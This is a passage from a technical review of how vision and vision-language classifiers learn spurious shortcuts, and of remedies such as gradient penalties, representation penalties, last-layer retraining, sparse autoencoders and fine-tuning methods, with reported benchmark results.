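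When nobody knows what to mask, the method can search for alternatives by training a network, masking the inputs that network is most sensitive to, and training another. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, but networks from later repetitions sometimes relied on the squares again. An expert still has to decide which of the resulting networks uses the right features.

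### Getting the regions from language

Drawing masks by hand is laborious. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) obtained them from CLIP. For the Waterbirds dataset, they used the prompts "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird" and computed which parts of each picture contributed to its similarity with the text. They then trained a ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds, penalizing its input gradients outside those parts. CLIP was needed only to locate the bird.

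The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs. Class weighting compensates for the smaller number of waterbirds but uses no information about backgrounds.

| Training | 5% of birds on the wrong background | No birds on the wrong background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1 ± 2.2 | 34.3 ± 7.3 |
| Class weighting | 73.7 ± 2.0 | 34.8 ± 6.7 |
| Penalty guided by CLIP | 76.5 ± 2.4 | 56.7 ± 3.9 |

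When the training data included some exceptions, the penalty beat class weighting by 2.8 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. The averages probably differ, but a single run of either method could come out ahead. The gain was much larger when the training data had no exceptions. In that case, the labels alone cannot separate the bird from the background, and the text adds information that the training data lack.

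Changing the prompts could also reverse the task. When the researchers used phrases such as "a landscape" and treated the background as the right answer, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. The training images and labels were unchanged, so the words helped determine which of two equally good rules the network learned.

Petryk and colleagues also ran tests on photographs of people. Nobody had deliberately added a shortcut to these, but women and men tended to appear in different surroundings. With the prompts "an image of a person" and "a photo of a person", accuracy rose from 66.8% to 74.2% for women and fell from 83.6% to 79.8% for men.

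The method fails when CLIP highlights the wrong part of the picture, because the network is then not penalized for using the distractor. It also cannot separate features that occupy the same pixels. For example, if race correlates with age in a set of portraits, a mask cannot hide one without hiding the other.

### Independence from a labelled shortcut

A label can identify a shortcut that does not occupy its own region of the image. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each training example has a main label $Y$, such as the type of bird, and an auxiliary label $V$ for the suspected shortcut, such as the background. The network needs $V$ only during training.

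Their method penalises differences between the representations of images with $V=0$ and $V=1$. It measures these with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between two groups in the average value of any function from a chosen family. For a suitable family, the MMD is zero only if both groups have the same distribution. If the two distributions are equal, the representation contains no information about the shortcut, so the main output layer, which receives only the representation, cannot use the shortcut.

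Used alone, the penalty would also damage the core feature. If 90% of pictures with water show waterbirds and 90% of pictures with land show landbirds, a representation of the bird alone still differs greatly between the two backgrounds. Makar and colleagues therefore give each example the weight

$$u(y,v)=\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(V=v)}{P(Y=y,\,V=v)}$$

If there are equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, a bird on its usual background gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56, and a bird on the other background gets 0.25/0.05 = 5. In the weighted data, both kinds of bird are equally common on both backgrounds. The penalty then no longer applies to representing the bird, but it still applies to representing the background.

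The researchers tested this on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the main label and the patient's sex as the shortcut. They selected training images so that most of the women had pneumonia and most of the men did not. The table gives the AUC, averaged over five runs, on new images with the same correlation and on images where pneumonia was equally common in women and men.

| Training | Same correlation | No correlation |
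|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weighting alone | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty without weighting | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty and weighting | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Weighting alone accounts for 0.07 of the 0.13 improvement on images without the correlation. A comparison with ordinary training would therefore exaggerate the penalty's contribution. The network trained with both still scored 0.10 lower on images without the correlation than on images with it. Under the researchers' assumptions, a network that ignored sex would have scored the same on both sets, so this one probably still relied on sex to some extent.

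The weights also require some training examples that break the shortcut. If no waterbird ever appears on land, the formula divides by zero, and the method cannot learn what such a picture should look like. A penalty on image regions can still work in that case. Both approaches need someone to know the shortcut or the relevant object in advance, but the penalty on representations also needs training examples labeled for the shortcut.

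### Choosing the weight

All these methods depend on the weight $\lambda$. If it is too small, the main loss dominates and the shortcut remains. If it is too large, the network satisfies the added term but performs worse on the task, perhaps no better than guessing.

Developers usually choose such settings by accuracy on validation data kept out of training. If the validation data contain the same shortcut, a network that uses it may score best, and the procedure will favour too small a weight. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the weight until the classification loss and the penalty are roughly equal. In their test, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

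Makar and colleagues first discard every network whose representations still differ significantly between the two shortcut groups on held-out data, then choose the most accurate of the rest. This guards against choosing a network whose penalty is small only because it has overfitted to its training examples.

In the Waterbirds experiments, Petryk and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on validation images in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. Developers can use such images to tell which settings work without the shortcut, even when the shortcut holds for every training image. They could also use the images more simply, for instance to retrain only the last layer, so a fair comparison would give the baseline the same images.

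### Requiring a diagnosis from each modality

In a model with several inputs, the auxiliary target can be the main label itself, predicted from one input at a time. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *UniMod*, applied this to medical diagnosis from images and clinical text. They fine-tuned an image-language model with 8 billion parameters to make three predictions for each patient, one from the image, one from the text and one from both. Their loss adds the errors of all three:

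$$L_{\text{cls}}=L_{\text{both}}+L_{\text{image}}+L_{\text{text}}$$

The model processes image and text separately until the final prediction, so the text cannot supply the answer to the image-only task. Training adds two losses. An alignment loss reduces the squared distance between a patient's image and text representations, and the other loss makes representations of patients with the same diagnosis similar within each modality.

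The researchers tested UniMod on glaucoma, using retinal photographs and clinical notes, and on fluid around the lungs, using chest X-rays and radiology reports. Before training, they removed obvious giveaways from the text. For instance, 98.6% of the notes contained the word "glaucoma", including many about patients without the disease. The table gives the AUC for each task.

| Training | Glaucoma | Fluid around the lungs |
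|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.734 | 0.909 |
| Text only | 0.814 | 0.961 |
| Both, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.716 | 0.908 |
| Both, best method for balancing modalities | 0.837 | 0.919 |
| UniMod | 0.850 | 0.966 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on both inputs did worse than training on either input alone, so it is a weak baseline. For glaucoma, UniMod improved on that baseline by 0.134 but on the text-only model by only 0.036. For fluid around the lungs, it improved on the text-only model by 0.005.

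Removing the alignment objective lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.850 to 0.835 for glaucoma and from 0.966 to 0.964 for fluid. Gu and colleagues attribute the largest improvement to the separate predictions.

The main test of shortcut learning removed one input. On the glaucoma data, UniMod scored 0.736 without the text and 0.813 without the image, compared with 0.627 and 0.703 for ordinary fine-tuning. UniMod's scores are almost identical to those of models trained on one input alone, so it preserved what each modality could contribute separately. This would be useful when a patient's notes are missing.

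UniMod addresses only unimodal shortcuts. The image-only loss would still reward relying on a hospital cue like the one in the pneumonia study. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests show which input a decision depends on, not whether it depends on spurious cues within that input. Each of their two datasets comes from a single institution, so the results do not show how UniMod would perform at another hospital.

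## Do these objectives change the internal computation, and does the change last?

When a network fails to recognise a cow on a beach, the fault may lie in its encoder or in the layer that turns the representation into an answer. Suppose the output layer is linear and computes

$$f=w_c z_c+w_s z_s$$

where $z_c$ is the part of the representation that carries the core feature, $z_s$ is the part that carries the shortcut, and the $w$ terms are the weights the layer gives them. The encoder may never have represented the cow's shape, in which case $z_c$ is useless. It may represent the shape while the output layer relies mostly on the grass, which is also why an auxiliary loss can fail. Or the network may represent the shape and give it enough weight to decide the answer. The first two cases look the same on a picture of a cow on a beach, but the second is much cheaper to repair.

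### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the second case is common. They trained ResNet-50 models on variants of Waterbirds and tested each on full images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Birds with backgrounds | Birds on grey |
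|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on their usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on their usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that never saw an exception in training did badly on complete pictures, but it recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the others, so its encoder must have represented the birds. Unfamiliar scenery can also lower scores in the first column, even when a network has not learned to associate that scenery with a kind of bird. The network in the last row never saw a background in this training, and it scored only 75.2% on complete pictures.

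Kirichenko and her co-authors then kept the encoder fixed and replaced the output layer with one trained on a small set with equal numbers of images from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy on the standard dataset rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a network stops relying on a cue that is usually right.

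These encoders were pretrained on ImageNet before they saw Waterbirds, so they may have learned some features of birds before they learned the shortcut. To check this, the researchers trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures that paired a simple digit with a harder image. When the digit always matched the class, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. A new classifier could still recover the harder feature from their representations with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. If it was a car or a truck, the classifier could do this only when the training data included some pictures where the digit didn't match the class. A shortcut can therefore also keep a network from representing the core feature well, at least when the shortcut is perfect and far simpler than that feature.

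Retraining the last layer also has a limited effect on texture bias. Doing so on images with misleading textures raised the shape bias of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

### Units that mix two features

A new output layer cannot easily separate features that the encoder has combined. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set had a coloured patch beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell from 94.3% to 77.7%.

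The researchers then mapped which parts of a picture activated individual units in the representation. Some units responded only to patches, and the new output layer did not use them. Others responded only to lesions. A third kind responded to the lesion unless the picture also contained a patch, in which case they responded to the patch instead. The new layer used some of these mixed units, so a patch could still influence the answer.

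The accuracy figures don't show the direction of that influence. After retraining, the network recognised 98.6% of malignant lesions with patches, a higher share than of those without patches. If it still treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done worse. But the researchers had made the malignant examples with patches by adding patches to existing pictures, both in the test set and in the retraining data, so the new layer may have learned to recognise the added patches.

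In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues first tried to separate the mixed units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation using many more units, few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the original. The researchers set to zero the 1% of new units whose activity correlated most with the shortcut, then passed the reconstruction to the unchanged output layer. With 25 labelled images per group, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from 67.9% to 83.3%, while last-layer retraining reached 78.4%. With AlexNet, an older network, the autoencoder method reached 41.2% and last-layer retraining reached 58.4%.

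### Why a probe does not show use

Researchers often look for a feature inside a network by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the frozen representation. Because the probe learns its own weights, its success depends on whether $z_c$ carries information, not on $w_c$, the weight the network gives to that information. If $w_c$ is zero, the network does not use the core feature at all, but a probe may still decode it perfectly. The networks that scored 0% on their worst group while their representations contained the harder digit are close to this extreme.

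The same applies to shortcuts. Stojnić and colleagues' models differed in how much camera type interfered with their answers, but those differences did not match how accurately a probe could predict camera settings. A more convincing test changes the feature and checks whether the answer changes too. Experimenters can change it in the input, for example by replacing the background, or inside the network. Ahsan and colleagues set some of the network's units to zero and left the output layer unchanged, so the resulting rise in accuracy is evidence that the original network had been using those units.

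### Which components CLIP uses

*From What to How* applies this idea to CLIP. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 components on the output of CLIP's image encoder. For each component, they estimated how much the similarity between an image and a text would fall without it. If $a_j$ is the activation of component $j$ and $y$ is the similarity, the estimate is

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

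A component with an activation of 2 that adds 0.01 to the similarity per unit of activation has a score of about 0.02. The similarity fell much faster when the researchers removed components in order of their scores than when they removed them at random, so the scores reflect real influence.

They next looked for pictures that CLIP confidently misclassified because one component contributed far more than usual. They found more than 220 failures of four kinds: those involving words with two meanings, such as "crane"; compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"; words printed in the picture; and misleading visual cues.

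The researchers used these failures in the earlier comparison, where misleading visual cues caused fewer errors with CLIP's text prompts than with linear classifiers, but ambiguous names and printed words caused more. Both methods used the same encoder, so the difference comes from how each one weights the encoder's features. Its size is less certain, because many of the test pictures were chosen for errors that CLIP made with text prompts, while 50 of the visual cues were already known to be artefacts of ImageNet.

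In one medical example, a classifier made a shortcut worse. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the representations of a CLIP model for skin lesions. Two of the components that most influenced the classifier responded to red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the test pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The researchers then trained a second classifier on representations with random amounts of the red component added. Adding red to the pictures lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 for the first, although the encoder had not changed.

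This work shows what CLIP uses but not whether its training objective is the reason, because it includes no encoder trained on the same pictures with a different loss. Palepu and Beam did compare two objectives using gradient maps, but a map of influential pixels does not identify the feature the network computes from them.

### Do images and text lead to the same representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they improve, whether they learn from pictures or text. If so, training them to match images with captions might only speed up a change that would happen anyway.

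To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues take $n$ pictures with captions. For each pair $i$, they find the $k$ pictures that the image network represents as most similar, $N_k^{\text{image}}(i)$, and the $k$ captions that the language model represents as most similar, $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$. The score is the average overlap:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\big|}{k}$$

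Better language models had internal representations more similar to those of image networks, even though neither had been trained on paired images and text. The representations in CLIP's image encoders were more similar to those of language models than the representations in other image networks were.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this measure captures only coarse agreement. On a collection like the original one, with 1,024 pairs and $k=10$, the score was 0.135, so an image and its caption shared on average 1.35 of their ten neighbours. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but the closest neighbours almost always differed. For a photograph of a car, for example, an image network may find other cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same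 make. Agreement was stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe two ways that comparisons between networks can overstate their similarity. Some similarity measures give higher scores to networks with longer representations, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deeper networks. Gröger and colleagues estimated both effects by shuffling the pairs, then corrected for them. The convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which examples were neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours among a thousand examples is also a coarse measure, so the remaining agreement may be the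 same overlap between broad categories.

Other evidence is mixed. According to Koepke and colleagues, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025) found that alignment depends on how much information the modalities share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what networks converge towards. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) bears more directly on how networks use their representations. For each word or class, it computes the direction inside a network that most increases the tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some words, roughly maps one model's directions onto another's, including for words left out of the fitting.

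An image network and a language model could converge closely and still rely on shortcuts. Cows and meadows occur together in both photographs and sentences, so the two models could represent cows similarly partly because both associate them with grass. They could also share a direction for "cow" that grass activates.

### Does fine-tuning remove a shortcut?

Developers may hope to remove a shortcut an encoder has learned by fine-tuning it on data without the cue. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested this with CIFAR-10 in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a small box to some of the training images, and its position revealed the class. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 originally trained with boxes in 80% of its images.

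| Method | No box | Box agrees with the class | Box in a random position | Box agrees, picture from another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning, medium steps | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

After ordinary fine-tuning with small steps, the network still predicted the class indicated by the box in 90.9% of pictures that showed something else, compared with about 10% for a network that did not use the box. This reliance on the box is not visible in the first column, where all four methods appear to have worked about equally well.

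Last-layer retraining worked on Waterbirds but failed here, and the choice of data can explain much of the difference. Data that contradict a shortcut are more useful for removing it than data without the cue. As with Palepu and Beam's stamped X-rays, clean images do little to change an existing weight on the cue because they don't contain it. Kirichenko and colleagues' balanced images showed backgrounds equally often with the right and the wrong bird, so a large weight on the background raised the loss.

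Lubana and colleagues relate their results to the line between two networks' parameters:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_1+t\,\theta_2$$

Two networks are linearly connected if the loss along the straight path between their weights never rises above a linear interpolation of their own losses. The researchers conjecture that networks without such a connection respond to different features, and support this with experiments and a proof for a simple case. Fine-tuning with small or medium steps usually produced a network that was still connected to the original and still used the box. Large steps could break the connection and remove the shortcut, but they can also destroy useful features. Fine-tuning also changed the network when the box had predicted the class perfectly, because the original network had learned nothing else it could use.

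Their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, is designed to make the loss rise along this line and to make the average representation of each class similar with and without the box. The method needs images of both kinds. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, where some reliance on the cue remained.

These networks learned from labels, so the experiment does not test whether a cross-modal objective makes a shortcut easier to remove.

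### Does fine-tuning undo CLIP's robustness?

Fine-tuning can also make a model rely more on shortcuts. OpenAI's linear classifier raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but not on the other datasets. Fine-tuning the encoder can change the representation as well. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's agreement with language models fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet, although this agreement is not a direct measure of accuracy.

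A small example shows how fine-tuning can remove robustness. Suppose the core feature has size 1 and the shortcut has size 1.5, and zero-shot CLIP gives them weights of 2 and 1. When they conflict, the output in favour of the right answer is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. In the fine-tuning data, the two features always agree, so each step changes their weights in proportion to their sizes. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.8 and 1.2, bringing the weights to 2.8 and 2.2. The output on ordinary images rises from 3.5 to 6.1, but on conflicting images it falls to 2.8 − 3.3 = −0.5, so the model now gets those images wrong.

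Weight averaging takes a point on the line between the two models' weights. Mixing three parts of the zero-shot model with one part of the fine-tuned model gives weights of 2.2 and 1.3. The output is then 0.25 on conflicting images, which is correct again, and 4.15 on ordinary images. Wortsman and colleagues (2021) applied this method to CLIP and reported that it was more accurate on shifted data than ordinary fine-tuning and kept most of the gain on the new task. In a real network, averaging works only if the loss stays low along the line. It is also unlikely to remove a shortcut that both models share.

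Another approach is to keep CLIP's contrastive loss during fine-tuning and write each label as a caption. Sachin Goyal and colleagues (2022) reported that this usually beat ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and shifted data. However, Wang and colleagues found no meaningful advantage from CLIP's loss when colours predicted the class. Both results are plausible. Keeping the loss may preserve what the model has already learned, but captions that give only the class name do not penalize reliance on a colour that predicts the class.

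Yang and colleagues (2023) described the shortcut in words and added contrastive loss terms that separate its representation from that of the class. They reported much higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method requires developers to know the shortcut already or find it first.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a similar aim for models that answer questions about pictures. One version shows the model an object and its background separately. Training preserves the right answer when the model sees only the object, and lowers the probability of naming the object when it sees only the background. The image encoder stays frozen, so any improvement must come from how later parts of the model use its output. The paper reports fewer errors caused by misleading backgrounds in most of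 its tests.

### How direct remedies compare

Methods that target worst-group accuracy directly set a standard for cross-modal training. Group-robust training, usually called Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in G}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. In practice, training gives more weight to groups with a high loss. This stops working if a large network memorises the exceptions until every group's training loss is near zero, so the method also needs strong measures against overfitting.

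The table gives worst-group accuracy as reported by Kirichenko and colleagues, except for the CHORD result. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, by Li and colleagues, introduced CHORD and reported that result. Just Train Twice trains one network to find difficult images and a second with more weight on those images.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 46.9% |
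| Just Train Twice | validation set, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group-robust training | training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| CHORD | none | 93.1% | 89.1% |

By comparison, OpenAI's zero-shot CLIP scored 70.1% on its worst group in Waterbirds, and a network trained with Petryk and colleagues' CLIP-guided penalty scored 76.5%. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they do show that large gains are possible on this benchmark with a network trained only on labels.

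CHORD uses several pretrained encoders to look for likely exceptions. Each encoder splits a class into images that resemble the class average and images that more closely resemble another class. A waterbird on land may fall into the second group because it looks like a landbird. CHORD then suppresses the difference between the two groups in the original network's representation. Images that return to their proper class after this step get more weight when CHORD retrains the output layer.

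CHORD never receives group labels, but on Waterbirds it retrains on a validation set with balanced backgrounds. Someone had to control the backgrounds to build that set, so the absence of labels is less impressive than it sounds. On CelebA, Li and colleagues replaced the extra encoders' splits with random ones to test whether the encoders mattered, and worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%.

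Language can help with this search without retraining the image encoder. In another test on CelebA, Li and colleagues had a model caption the pictures, then used a language model's representations of the captions to propose a split. Worst-group accuracy was 1.5 points higher than when they used the original network's representation alone.
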